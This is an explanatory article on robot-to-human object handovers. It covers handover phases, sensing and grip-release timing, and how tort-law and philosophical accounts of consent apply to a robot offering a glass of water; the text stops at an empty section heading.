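# How a robot can tell that a person wants to take an object, and when it should let go

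## What happens when a robot hands an object to a person?

In a handover, one agent passes an object directly from its own grip to another agent's. The giver holds the object at the start, and the receiver is meant to hold it at the end. A robot giver has to bring the object within the person's reach, work out whether the person is taking it, and open its gripper at the right moment. Engineers have worked on carrying the object and timing its release since at least the 1990s, but they have paid less attention to whether the person wants it. A person may be able to hold a glass but not be trying to take it, or may take it without having agreed to.

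Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the robotics literature. The survey predates robots that learn handovers with large neural networks, but later papers still use its terms. It divides handovers into direct ones, in which the object passes from hand to hand, and indirect ones, in which the giver puts the object on a surface and the receiver picks it up. Indirect handovers let the receiver choose when and how to grasp, while direct ones save the receiver some movement, which matters to someone who cannot easily lean forward. Almost all the robotics research in the survey concerns direct handovers.

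### Where robots hand things to people now

Much of the evidence from homes and elder care comes from supervised trials. Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, refer to at least 12 empirical studies in which humanoid robots supported everyday life, social interaction or physical training. These studies cover much more than handovers. Consumer robots have nearly comparable hardware. 1X's home robot NEO has hands with touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, reports that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores.

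Hospitals have a longer history with robots that hand over surgical instruments. Kernbach and colleagues describe Penelope, which uses speech recognition and machine vision to deliver instruments to surgeons and collect them again, and Quirubot, which recognises 27 instruments. Humanoid robots in healthcare are still in pilots where a person controls them remotely, and Kernbach and colleagues find no meaningful studies yet that show safety or better surgical outcomes. Stabenow, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Action recognition in medical environments for robotic assistance* that hospitals are beginning to introduce robots that fetch supplies on ordinary wards.

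In a typical workshop handover, a robot carries a tool or a part to a co-worker who needs it. *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* still calls robot-to-human handover a new concept in that setting. Many factory robots don't hand objects to people, so they never have to judge whether a person wants to take one. For example, Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026) has pictures from a plant where nearly 20 humanoids load and unload a production line.

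### Bringing a glass of water

Ortenzi and colleagues divide a handover into two phases. The pre-handover phase covers everything until the receiver first touches the object, including communication, grasping and carrying, and the physical handover covers everything after. Stabenow and colleagues combined this division with an older scheme by Strabala and colleagues into six phases: idle, approach, reach, transfer, retract and use. When a one-armed robot with a two-fingered gripper brings a glass of water to a person in an armchair, it goes through approach, reach, transfer and retract.

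During the approach, the robot drives or walks toward the person with the glass already in its gripper. Ortenzi and colleagues describe two ways a handover can start. The receiver may ask for an object, as a mechanic under a car asks for a tool, or the giver may want the receiver to do something with it, such as put it away. A nurse or a relative may also have sent the glass of water. In that case the person in the armchair hasn't asked for it, and may not agree to take it when the robot stops in front of them.

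The reach is the movement of the arm to the point of exchange. Between people, both arms usually move at once and meet roughly midway. The robot also has to present the glass so that a hand can get round it. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) defines this requirement geometrically for a simulated test. Some part of the object must enter a sphere of 10 cm radius, centred 12 cm out from the receiver's palm. The robot must not touch the hand on the way, and its gripper's fingers must stay clear of the region the receiver would grip, at least for objects with an obvious handle, such as screwdrivers. Gripping a glass near the base leaves its sides free for the receiver.

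A robot can also change how it offers an object while the person's hand is moving. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to generate images of hands holding an object for a given task. Their robot compared these images with the person's hand pose in real time and offered the object to suit the closest match. Of 12 participants, 83.3% thought the robot understood the task better than the previous leading method did.

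Recent research focuses heavily on the phase before the physical handover. In the simulation that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, the receiving hand never moves or closes, so the score doesn't depend on when the gripper opens. Ortenzi and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that researchers studied the physical phase less often than the one before it.

Physical transfer lasts from the receiver's first touch of the glass until the robot has released it. Both parties hold the glass in this interval, and two kinds of force describe what each of them is doing. Grip force is the squeeze with which a hand or gripper holds the object. Load force is the share of the object's weight, and of any pull on it, that the hand or gripper carries. Suppose the full glass weighs 4 newtons (N), which is about 400 grams. As long as it stays still and nobody pulls it sideways or presses it down,

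load on the robot + load on the person = 4 N.

If a glass weighs 4 N and the person lifts with 3 N, the robot carries the remaining 1 N. The grip needed to hold the glass falls with the load, because friction stops the glass from sliding. Two fingers that each press with a force G can support at most 2μG, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. With μ at 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4 N to hold the whole glass, but only 1 N once the person has taken three quarters of the weight. A wet glass has a lower μ and needs a harder squeeze. People handing over an object loosen their grip roughly in line with the load, and some robot controllers copy them.

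In the retreat, the robot's fingers clear the glass and its arm draws back. Strabala and colleagues counted this movement as part of the transfer, but it is practical to treat it separately because the robot's force sensors can no longer detect the glass once the fingers have left it. If the glass slips then, the robot needs a camera or some other optical sensor to detect the fall. Ortenzi and colleagues report that human givers also depend mainly on sight to notice that an object is falling.

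### What each sensor can and cannot observe

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, often with depth | Position and posture of the person, the hand and the glass, before and after contact | Force, and any contact hidden behind a hand, the gripper or the object |
| Force-torque sensor at the wrist | The total push, pull and twist on the gripper and whatever it holds | How that total divides among separate contacts, and whether a hand surrounds the glass |
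| Joint torque sensors in the arm | The turning force at each joint, from which the robot can estimate an outside push | The same things as the wrist sensor, with more error from the arm's own weight, motion and friction |
| Tactile sensors in the fingertips | The strength and direction of the force where the robot's fingers touch the glass | Contacts elsewhere on the glass, and everything before the person touches it |

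In the systems that Ortenzi and colleagues surveyed, the robot relies mainly on vision before contact and mainly on force sensing afterwards. The switch comes at a difficult moment, because a hand closing around a glass hides both the glass and its own fingers from the camera.

Camera-based software also misclassifies movements in plain view. Stabenow and colleagues filmed hospital staff re-enacting 20 wound dressings on a dummy while a colleague passed them materials, and trained software to name the phase in each frame. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.941, where 1 would mean no missed and no false detections. It still had trouble telling approach from reach, because one quickly turns into the other. The score also weights each phase by its number of frames, so it mostly reflects the roughly 85% of frames in which the staff member was busy with the patient.

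*Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) describes a robot that uses a camera and a wrist sensor to hand over objects. The robot first weighs the object. The camera then roughly locates the person's hand, and the gripper moves towards it. Meanwhile, the software corrects the wrist reading for the gripper's own weight and motion to isolate the force the person applies. When this force exceeds 0.5 N, a little above the sensor's usual noise, the robot registers a contact. From then on, it uses only force to decide when to let go.

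Joint torque sensors play a small part in this literature. Ortenzi and colleagues mention a release controller that used force readings from the robot's elbow. One advantage of this approach is that some arms already contain such sensors. The drawback is that everything between the joint and the object adds to the reading, and the robot has to subtract it.

Fingertip sensors sit where the robot holds the object. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) used fingertips that each contain seven small magnetic elements. These shift under pressure, and a trained model uses the shifts to estimate the size and direction of the force. While recording handovers, the team paused for about a minute and a half after every five, partly to rest the sensors and recalibrate the force estimates. A robot that serves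 drinks all afternoon would need some substitute for those pauses.

### Keep holding, let go, withdraw or ask

The robot uses these readings to decide what to do, and it keeps deciding for as long as it offers the glass. It can keep holding, which is the right response when somebody bumps the glass by accident, or it can let go. It can also ask the person, or withdraw the glass and perhaps set it down on a side table, which turns a direct handover into an indirect one.

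Robots seldom have all four options in practice. The controller that Li and colleagues built checks 50 times a second whether the person has a firm grasp, meaning one that can support the object and resist small disturbances. The gripper opens if the check succeeds, and otherwise the robot holds on. If the robot never let go, the trial ended when the participant asked the experimenter to step in. Marra and colleagues likewise scored every trial as one where the robot should either release or hold. Neither experiment included withdrawing, and Li and colleagues had told their participants to take the object anyway.

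Having the robot ask the person is technically easy by comparison, and Kernbach and colleagues imagine robot nurses that confirm by voice what they are doing. But Ortenzi and colleagues cite evidence that speech can make coordination worse when partners must divide their attention between listening and looking.

The robot can release the object too early or too late. Early release means letting go before the person has a firm grasp or wants the object, so a full glass could fall, break and spill on them. Late release means holding on after the person has a firm grasp and is trying to take the object, so they have to tug it out of the gripper. The University of British Columbia's *Human-Robot Handover* describes the same two hazards, a dropped object and a receiver "pulling very hard". Participants in the experiments by Li and colleagues experienced both. One wrote that a simple release rule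 "drops the object a bit early" and complained about a different rule that "I have grabbed the object but the robot is still holding it".

By this definition, a robot can release an object too early even if the object doesn't fall. For example, if a person grips a glass firmly to push it away, a robot that lets go then has released it too early.

### Why one signal is not enough

Many robots release an object when they sense an upward pull, since a person who takes a glass normally lifts it. Li and colleagues point out that an accidental touch from below produces the same signal at the robot's wrist.

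Before anyone touches the glass of water, the robot supports a load of 4 N. If the person in the armchair reaches for a book and the back of their hand brushes the base of the glass, pushing it up with 1 N, the load drops to 3 N. The load drops by the same amount if the person closes their fingers round the glass and begins to lift with 1 N. A robot that opens its gripper at an upward force of 1 N would let go in both cases, and in the first the glass would tip off the back of the person's hand.

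Raising the threshold does not solve this problem, because people can push as hard as they pull. In one trial by Marra and colleagues, a participant gave a box two brief tugs that peaked at 3.8 N, the same peak as the real pull that followed. Each tug lasted about 0.2 seconds and the real pull lasted 1.5 seconds, but a robot that looks only at the latest force reading cannot detect that difference. A record of the last second or so would be enough to distinguish them, but not to interpret a person who rests a hand under the glass for several seconds while deciding whether to take it.

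A camera can help if it has a clear view, since fingers wrapped round a glass look different from knuckles underneath it. By combining image, force and time, a robot can resolve much of the uncertainty about whether a person has hold of the glass, but less of the uncertainty about whether they want it. A person may grab a glass firmly and keep hold of it only because the robot has pushed it towards them and they are afraid of a spill.

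## What counts as consent to take an object?

A person who takes a glass is usually able to hold it, intending to take it (taking intent) and willing to have it. The cases below show how a person can meet some of these conditions without the others.

| Situation | Can the person hold it? | Are they trying to take it? | Are they willing to have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man lifts the glass of water he asked for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
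| A woman with weak hands tugs at a full jug she asked for | No | Yes | Yes |
| A man on the phone steadies the tea he ordered, meaning to take it in a minute | Yes | No | Yes |
| A visitor grabs a falling cup she never wanted | Yes | Yes | No |
| A patient grips a cup of medicine to push it away | Yes | No | No |

The woman with weak hands has clearly consented to take the jug, but if the robot let go for that reason, it would drop the jug in her lap. The visitor's case is the hardest to detect, because the forces on the cup may be the same as if she had ordered the tea. Letting go may still be sensible, since a struggle over the cup would spill the tea, but the robot should then offer to take the cup back.

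To judge whether a person is willing to take an object, a robot needs to know what the person has said, how they behaved before the object came near them, and who sent it.

### Kinds of consent in tort law

In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) sort consent for robots into kinds taken from the law of intentional torts. Intentional torts are deliberate acts, such as unwanted touching or taking someone's property, for which the wrongdoer owes the victim damages. They chose tort law over contract law because most everyday encounters involve no contract, and over criminal law because criminal law raises questions of guilt and punishment. They use the law as a guide to manners and social norms, and don't suggest that robots should have legal status.

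Actual consent is a person's own willingness to permit an act. It is express if they put it into words and inferred if others work it out from their conduct. A person who tells the robot "yes, I'll have the water" consents expressly. If they reach out and close a hand round the glass as it arrives, the robot can infer consent. The line between the two is blurred even in the paper, which treats a scene where a woman holds out her glass and asks for water as inferred consent.

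Express consent can also be indirect. A hotel guest who asks a porter "Can you pick up my bag, please? It's quite heavy" is making a request, although the question is literally about the porter's ability. When a head waiter says "May I?" to a guest, the guest extends his arms and the waiter takes his coat. Neither mentions the coat, and the guest has certainly not agreed to be searched. A robot that held out a tray with water and pills and asked "May I?" would have trouble interpreting a nod.

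Apparent consent exists when a person does not consent but the other party reasonably believes that they do. For example, a man shakes hands after a business meeting with someone who, unknown to him, objects to being touched. The belief can rest on the person's conduct, on what other people do, or on custom. A robot might rely on apparent consent if a hospital visitor took a cup of tea from it because she thought she was supposed to pass it to the patient. Sarathy and colleagues regard this as a lesser form of consent, which permits the act without making it right. It also doesn't apply if the other party knows that the belief is wrong. For example, a robot with a record that a resident never drinks coffee can't appeal to the custom of serving coffee at breakfast.

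With presumed consent, the actor knows that the person has not consented but reasonably believes that they would if asked. Examples are pushing a child out of the path of a car and tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions, which is minor and customary contact. A robot might presume consent when it puts a walking stick into the hand of someone who is starting to fall. Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether robots should ever do this, since presuming consent takes a decision away from the person. In most handovers a robot has time to ask, so it has little justification for presuming consent.

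Constructive consent goes further and permits an act over the person's open objection, on the ground that a reasonable person would agree. In the paper's example, a police officer orders a driver to wait in his car at the scene of an accident. It is hard to think of a handover that works this way. A robot in a burning building could keep offering a smoke mask to someone who waves it away, but it could not complete the handover until they took it.

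Sarathy and colleagues add reluctant consent, which matters more to good manners than to the law. In their example, a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes her through a part of town she associates with a past trauma. Her silence might protect the driver in court, but a considerate driver would notice her looking away from the window and suggest another route. Similarly, a resident might take a glass because the robot will not leave until they do, and the robot's sensors would register an ordinary handover. The law is unclear about whether the driver had a duty to offer alternatives, but a robot can easily offer to leave the glass on the table.

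### Capacity, conditions and changes of mind

Consent is valid only from someone with the capacity to give it, which courts judge mainly by age and mental competence. If a small child tries to take a pair of scissors, the robot should keep hold of them, even though the child wants them and is able to hold them. The answer is less clear for adults with dementia. Someone who can't weigh the risks of a drug may still know whether they are thirsty, so a robot should not ignore all their choices.

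Consent must also be voluntary, and it can carry conditions. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a customer who will have more wine "only if it is a 1991 Argentinian Malbec". A person who asked for decaffeinated coffee has not consented to regular coffee, even if they reach for the cup because they can't tell the difference.

A person can revoke consent at any time, and a robot that takes ten minutes to find a glass gives them plenty of time to do so. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, treats this as a form of decay that gets worse when robots pass tasks to one another. In one scenario a patient agrees to "daily care" from a robot nurse, which asks a pharmacy robot for medicine, which in turn has a bedside robot administer it three hours later. Haklidir proposes that the robots compute a score and ask the patient again if it exceeds a threshold:

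score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time elapsed + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × ambiguity of the original consent.

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. For the medicine they are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.495. This is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead. The weights and the threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir notes that real ones would need empirical work.

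A glass of water would probably score about as low as the pillow, although people change their minds about water too. The score measures how risky it is to rely on earlier consent. It doesn't include how the person behaves when the robot arrives, which the robot can observe during a handover. The person can easily change their mind until the robot lets go of the glass. After that, they have to hand it back or find somewhere to put it.

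### From taking things to giving them

Most of Sarathy and colleagues' examples involve taking things or touching people, such as a waiter clearing a plate or a nurse taking a patient's blood pressure. Their closest example to offering an object is a waiter who is about to refill a wine glass when the customer turns a palm down over it and says "not yet". They class this as withholding consent for the time being, as distinct from denying it.

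Much of their scheme carries over unchanged, including capacity, conditions and revocation, which work the same way whether the robot is giving or taking an object. But a robot that takes a customer's half-eaten meal deprives them of something they own, while a person who is offered a glass can decline it and be no worse off. A robot giver wrongs someone mainly by pressing an object against their body, or by leaving them with something hot, heavy or unwelcome to deal with. It therefore needs less evidence of consent to hand over a paper napkin than a mug of tea.

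Giving an object also requires more from the other person than taking one away. A waiter can clear a plate while the customer sits still, but a robot can't complete a direct handover unless the receiver grasps the object. This requirement doesn't fully protect someone who doesn't want the object. They can keep their hands in their lap, but a grasp that the robot has provoked is not voluntary, so under tort law it does not count as consent.

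### Agreement between two parties

*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) treats a handover as something two parties agree to do together, whereas on the tort account one person permits what another does. The paper builds on the work of the psychologist Herbert Clark, who described how people coordinate joint activities using common ground, the information they believe they share. Before a handover, both parties must establish that they are "willing and able". One proposes the handover and the other accepts, through words, gestures or context. They also have to settle when and where it will happen, sometimes in the same movement.

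Strabala and colleagues illustrate this with four cases, in which agreement forms at different moments.

- **Care-giver.** A patient asks for a glass of water and the care-giver says yes. They have agreed before the care-giver fetches the glass, and the looks they exchange later only settle the timing.
- **Mechanic.** A mechanic working under a car reaches out a hand and asks for a wrench. The assistant's job is to supply tools, so the request and the context are enough to establish agreement. The timing stays open until the assistant puts the wrench in the mechanic's hand.
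- **Fire brigade.** People in a line pass buckets of water towards a fire. They agreed by joining the line, and nobody asks before each bucket. The rhythm of the work sets the timing.
- **Flyer.** An employee on a busy university pavement holds out a concert flyer to a passer-by. They have no agreement until the passer-by reaches back or meets the employee's eye, which happens after the employee has finished reaching.

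The care-giver therefore holds out an arm to carry out an agreement, while the employee does so only to propose one. If a robot brings water on a nurse's orders and the person in the armchair has not asked for anything, the robot is in the position of the employee with the flyers, even though it may look like the care-giver. It should wait for the person to accept. Eye contact seems a rather weak sign of acceptance, since a passer-by may look up to say "no, thanks".

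The four cases are illustrations. In Strabala and colleagues' experiments, either the task implied agreement or participants asked for a particular object. We can therefore learn from their data how people coordinate a handover they have already agreed to, but little about how people agree or decline.

The joint account and the tort account differ most over changes of mind. In Clark's theory, once people have committed themselves, a failure by one of them affects how others see everyone involved, so there is social pressure not to back out. That pressure is useful in a bucket line, because the volunteers depend on one another. But a person has no obligation to the robot to take a glass of water they no longer want. The joint account is a good guide to coordinating a handover, but a robot should follow tort law and let the person back out freely.

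### A state of mind or a public act?

Both accounts leave open whether a decision alone counts as consent. Suppose a woman in an armchair decides to accept the water but has not yet moved or spoken. Philosophers disagree about whether she has consented.

Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is a state of mind in which a person waives their objection to an act, and that outward signs are only evidence of it. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. Failing to protest is too ambiguous to count.

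Part of their dispute concerns an analogy with abandoned property. Alexander imagines that Jane leaves a troublesome lawn mower in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, thinking that it still belongs to her. Alexander argues that Jim has attempted theft but not committed it, because Jane's decision had already ended her ownership. If a private decision can end ownership, it can presumably also waive an objection.

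Dougherty replies with the example of a forgotten scarf. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party and decides it isn't worth collecting, but later changes her mind and asks for it back. The scarf still seems to be hers, so her private decision can't have been final. Dougherty thinks people are free to change their minds about abandoning something until they indicate their decision. If consent works the same way, the woman in the armchair can silently change her mind about taking the water any number of times, and the robot doesn't have her consent until she shows some sign of it.

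Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives a different argument for basing consent on public behaviour. If consent depended on a hidden attitude, nobody who needed permission could be sure of having received it, and a conscientious surgeon might refuse to perform an operation that a patient sincerely wants. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is enough, even if the right attitude is missing, provided that the community knows the behaviour signals consent and people can generally avoid it without undue hardship. Someone who tells a flatmate "feel free to borrow my car" can't complain afterwards that they didn't mean it.

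Under these conditions, not every firm grasp counts as consent. Closing a hand round an offered glass normally meets both, because people recognise the gesture and can easily avoid it. Grabbing a falling cup fails the second, because the visitor could avoid the gesture only by letting the tea spill. A robot could apply this test without knowing what she was thinking, as long as it knew that the cup was slipping.

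Bolinger also discusses a doctor who receives a signed consent form from a nurse and operates, although the patient never signed it. The doctor is blameless, but the operation still wrongs the patient, who did nothing to cause the mistake. A robot that relies on a nurse's word that a patient wants water is in a similar position, with much less at stake. Bolinger requires anyone relying on consent to get a clearer signal if one is easy to get and a mistake would be serious for the other person. A robot that can talk could ask the person before handing over anything hot or sharp.

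In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) keeps the idea that consent is a state of mind, but also requires something of the person who receives it. In a thought experiment, everyone is connected to a device that lights up when they waive a claim, such as the claim that others not take their car. Renzo thinks that a person who watches for the light would be allowed to take the car as soon as it came on, before the owner tried to communicate anything. A device that detected only desires would not be enough, because people can want something and still decide not to permit it.

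Renzo also argues that people should respond to signs of what a person has actually decided, even if prediction would be more accurate over the long run, because autonomy is a value to respect in each case. Suppose a resident has accepted water at three o'clock on 99 of the last 100 afternoons. A robot that relied on this record would usually be right, but it would make the same prediction on a day when the resident had decided against having water. Renzo calls consent "defective" when the other party pays no attention to it. Defective consent still gives permission, but the other party may owe an apology or an explanation.

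Each of these views would have a robot look for different evidence. If Alexander is right, the robot should consider anything that bears on the person's attitude, including their words, facial expression and habits. On Dougherty's view, it should wait for a visible act. An open hand rising to meet the glass might be enough for water, but strong medicine would need a clear yes addressed to the robot. A designer who followed Bolinger would list the gestures that people recognise as acceptance and check that nothing had forced or cancelled them. Renzo's view allows subtler signs, but they have to come from this person on this occasion.

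The views can also differ on whether a guest who takes a drink only out of politeness has consented. For Dougherty and Bolinger, the gesture can be enough. For Alexander, consent depends on whether the guest has inwardly waived any objection, which the guest can do without wanting the drink. None of them would require the robot to establish that the guest is thirsty.

### Is consent the right concept?

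Lintvedt (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction*, argues that robotics researchers use the word "consent" too loosely, treating it as interchangeable with "informed consent". They concentrate on informational privacy, although a robot with a body also intrudes on physical privacy. For example, the HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* page, which offers design guidance, discusses consent largely in terms of observation and data collection.

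In the slides for an earlier talk, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt (2022) asks, "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" The question is useful when a robot brings a glass of water to a care home resident. A relative may have agreed to the robot's cameras, the manager to its presence in the building, and a nurse to this particular errand, but none of them has agreed on the resident's behalf to take the glass.

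Lintvedt also claims, more radically, that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be impossible to obtain. People can't easily understand what such a robot can do or is trying to do, and being able to answer yes or no does not make a choice informed or free. Haklidir cites a similar worry about factories, where workers may formally agree to work beside robots without understanding what that involves.

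Safety rules alone are not enough, because a robot could follow them and still hand tea to people who had just said no. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space. As Haklidir points out, it does not require a robot to check that the people there have agreed to what it is doing.

The best reply to Lintvedt is that taking a glass involves much less than accepting a robot into one's home. To take the glass knowingly, a person needs to know what is in it, whether it is hot or heavy, and roughly when the robot will let go. They can learn this by looking or by being told. They don't need to understand the robot's software, just as a diner can take a glass from a waiter without knowing how the waiter thinks. Sarathy and colleagues also avoid the confusion Lintvedt describes by treating informed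 consent as a separate doctrine about the risks of medical procedures.

This reply works for water but much less well for medicine, because a patient can't see the risks by looking at the cup. It is also weaker for someone who depends on the robot for every drink and may not feel free to refuse one. In those cases a nurse or carer should get the person's consent beforehand, and the robot should still keep hold of the cup if the person turns it away.

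## What can the robot read before the person touches the object?

A robot that holds out a glass usually has a few seconds to watch the person before their hand arrives. If the person doesn't want the glass, this is the best time to find out, because the robot can still draw back without pulling it from their fingers. A camera and a microphone can pick up where the person is looking, which way their head and body face, what their hands are doing, what they are busy with and what they say. Many handover researchers leave these cues out. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) notes that only a minority of the work Ortenzi and colleagues surveyed considers communication cues.

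### From a glance to a spoken request

Gaze shows what a person is attending to. Someone who looks at the glass has probably noticed it, but people also look at things they don't want, such as to check that a robot isn't about to spill something on them. Head and body orientation show attention less precisely, but a robot can measure them without a clear view of the eyes. People can take an object more easily when they face the robot, but they also turn to face a robot that is blocking their way.

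An open hand that rises towards the glass is the clearest silent sign that the person wants to take it. Fingers that curve to fit the glass also suggest that the person is about to hold it, while a flat palm facing the robot usually means stop. The robot that Scheidemann and colleagues built uses hand shape to choose how to present an object, but not to decide whether the person wants it.

Hand shape is not always enough even to predict what the hand will do. In *Robot to Human Object Handover using Vision and Joint Torque Sensor Modalities*, Mohandes, Moradi and colleagues (2022) put a camera on a robot's wrist. One version of their robot let go as soon as the camera detected at least three fingertips, including the thumb, around the object. When 30 volunteers each pushed the object, the robot let go all 30 times, because a hand that pushes can look the same as a hand that pulls.

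Free hands are evidence that a person can take the glass, but much weaker evidence that they want it. A man with a phone in one hand and a plate in the other can't take a glass, even if he has asked for it. The person's current task is mostly evidence of when they will be ready to take an object. Someone gluing pieces of wood together is probably ready for the third piece once they have finished pressing the first two into place.

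Speech is the only one of these cues that can state willingness outright. A person who says "not now" while looking straight at the glass has declined it for the moment. Speech can also be vague about which object the person means, and there gaze can help. Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, describe a robot that fetches things the user can't reach. The user sits at a monitor that shows the robot's view of a table and asks for an object aloud, while a camera films their face. The software estimates the direction of their gaze as

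gaze direction = α × head direction + (1 − α) × eye direction,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and calculates where the line meets the screen. The head direction is there because the eye-tracking model is precise for small eye movements but copes badly with extreme head positions. If the user asks for a mug and there are two identical mugs on the table, their gaze picks out one of them.

Chen and colleagues call this modelling human intent, but they model only which object the user means. The user shows that they want something by asking for it, which a person staring silently at a mug has not done.

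### How people show that they are ready

Strabala and colleagues describe two studies of people handing things to each other. In the first, five pairs of strangers took turns as care-giver and care-receiver in a room furnished as a kitchen. The receiver either sat reading a magazine or stood packing a box, and asked the giver to fetch ten household items one at a time. Each pair completed 40 trials. The researchers coded the videos for how the partners carried objects, signalled and reached.

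Receivers often made grabbing gestures with one or both hands as the giver approached. They did this significantly more often for a cup, a pen, or a tray with a glass of water on it than for the other items. The researchers suggest that receivers were reassuring the giver that they were ready, because dropping these objects causes more trouble. This explanation fits the tray better than the pen. If people treat robots the same way, a missing gesture is stronger evidence that the person isn't ready when the robot brings water than when it brings a newspaper, which people will often take without preparing.

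Most handovers followed one of three patterns. In 58% of trials, the giver came close and moved the object towards the receiver's hand, and the receiver took it. In 34%, the giver held out the object while the two were still too far apart to reach each other, and both closed the gap. In 7%, the receiver held out a hand, ready to grab, without looking at the giver, who walked up and put the object into it. These receivers had just asked for the object, so the gesture was clear without eye contact.

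Givers also adapted to the receiver's attention. They usually began to reach out before they had stopped walking, but not when the receiver was looking at something else. They carried objects in both hands 66% of the time, although none of the objects was heavy, and then lowered one hand and extended the other to offer the object. Strabala and colleagues think the two-handed posture signals that the giver is not offering the object yet.

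A robot can create a similar contrast by keeping the glass close to its body and then extending its arm. In an online survey, the same research group showed 50 people pictures of a robot holding a bottled drink in 15 poses. Respondents saw four of the poses as handing over more than as any other action, and only those four had an extended arm. Among them, the share of respondents who saw a handover ranged from 37% to 92%. A robot should make its offer easy to recognise so that the person knows they can take the object.

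### Predicting a reach from the three seconds before it

The second study was much larger. In *Learning the Communication of Intent Prior to Physical Collaboration* (2012), Strabala, Lee and colleagues asked 27 pairs to act as roommates packing a picnic basket after coming home from shopping. Both partners had lists of items to bring, and the food was spread between a grocery bag, the cabinets and the refrigerator, so each had reasons to give and to receive. The researchers did not tell the pairs that the study was about handovers. The pairs performed 248, about nine in each session of roughly 250 seconds.

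A coder annotated the video ten times per second, marking where both people were looking, which way they faced, whether their hands were full, how far apart they stood and when they reached. The researchers then cut out three-second sequences. Some ended just as a giver began to reach out with an object. Others preceded a different action, such as putting something on the table for the partner, or came from moments when neither person was about to signal anything.

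Software searched these sequences for patterns of events, such as turning from side-on to face the partner. It ignored how long each event lasted and scored each match between 0 and 1, so that a small error in coding the events would not hide a pattern. Several rounds of expanding and pruning produced 1,371 candidate patterns. The best classifier was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. It predicted 82% of the reaching actions in the test data.

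The tree's main path combines four conditions:

- In the last three seconds, the giver's hand has not received an object, and neither person has put an object down for the other to pick up.
- The giver is holding an object and is not facing away from the receiver.
- The giver turns to face the receiver while the receiver looks towards the giver.
- The giver looks at the object or at the receiver.

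When all four were true, a handover with that hand followed directly 89% of the time. This probability depends on how many uneventful moments the data contain. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the combination occurs before 90% of handovers and in 11% of other moments. If the data contain equal numbers of both, a handover follows the combination 89% of the time. In the kitchen, however, only about one three-second stretch in nine ended in a handover, and at that rate a handover would follow the combination only about half the time. A robot that watches people all day would face the same problem, because most of the time nobody is handing anything over.

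Joint attention usually came before a reach. The receiver looked towards the giver's face, body or hands, and the giver looked at the object or at the receiver, not necessarily at the same moment. Each could see that the other was available without their eyes meeting. Eye contact was less useful than the researchers had expected. It occurred in 43% of the sequences before a reach, compared with 11% of random sequences, so it carried some information, but a robot that waited for it would have missed more than half of the reaches. A classifier that used only eye contact did significantly worse than the tree.

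Distance did not distinguish the two kinds of sequence either. Givers began 37% of their reaches from 1.5 to 2.75 metres away and almost 18% from further than that, often while still walking. People who know a handover is coming don't wait until they are within arm's length to start reaching, so a robot should start looking for cues while it is still crossing the room.

Eye contact and distance may still matter to people despite these two results. The tree uses only cues that help distinguish the two kinds of sequence, so it drops those that are common to both or that duplicate other cues. Strabala and colleagues acknowledge that it may have dropped important social cues this way. The tree also misses handovers with no advance communication, such as when a giver holds out an object while continuing another task and waits for the partner to take it.

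A larger limitation for a robot giver is that the tree predicts when the giver will reach, which the robot already knows. Of the four conditions, only the receiver's look towards the giver depends on what the receiver does at the time of the offer. Strabala and colleagues sensibly conclude that a robot should wait for the person to glance its way before it extends its arm. The glance shows that the person is paying attention, but the study can't show how well it predicts willingness, because the researchers did not label any sequences as refusals.

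### Adding gaze to the decision to let go

Grigore, Eder and colleagues (2013), in *Joint action understanding improves robot-to-human object handover*, used gaze to help decide when the robot should release the object. Their controller has two layers. The lower layer handles the physical handover with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that uses a series of measurements to estimate a state it can't observe directly, in this case the stage the handover has reached. The upper layer models how human receivers typically behave and adds their eye gaze and head orientation to the decision.

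A robot with only the lower layer might let go of a glass because the physical evidence looked right, even though the person holding it was turning to answer someone. Adding the upper layer significantly raised the rate of successful handovers. Mohandes and colleagues report a 75.6% success rate for the system in a comparison of several robots, but they give no matching figure for the version without gaze, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The other rates in their comparison range from 40% to 98%, but they can't be used to rank the robots because the settings were very different, including a robot that handed flyers to passers-by.

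The result is good evidence that a person's attention helps a robot time its release, since a person watching the glass is less likely to drop it. It is weaker evidence about consent, because a success rate includes all completed handovers, whether or not the person wanted the object.

### When the receiver is busy

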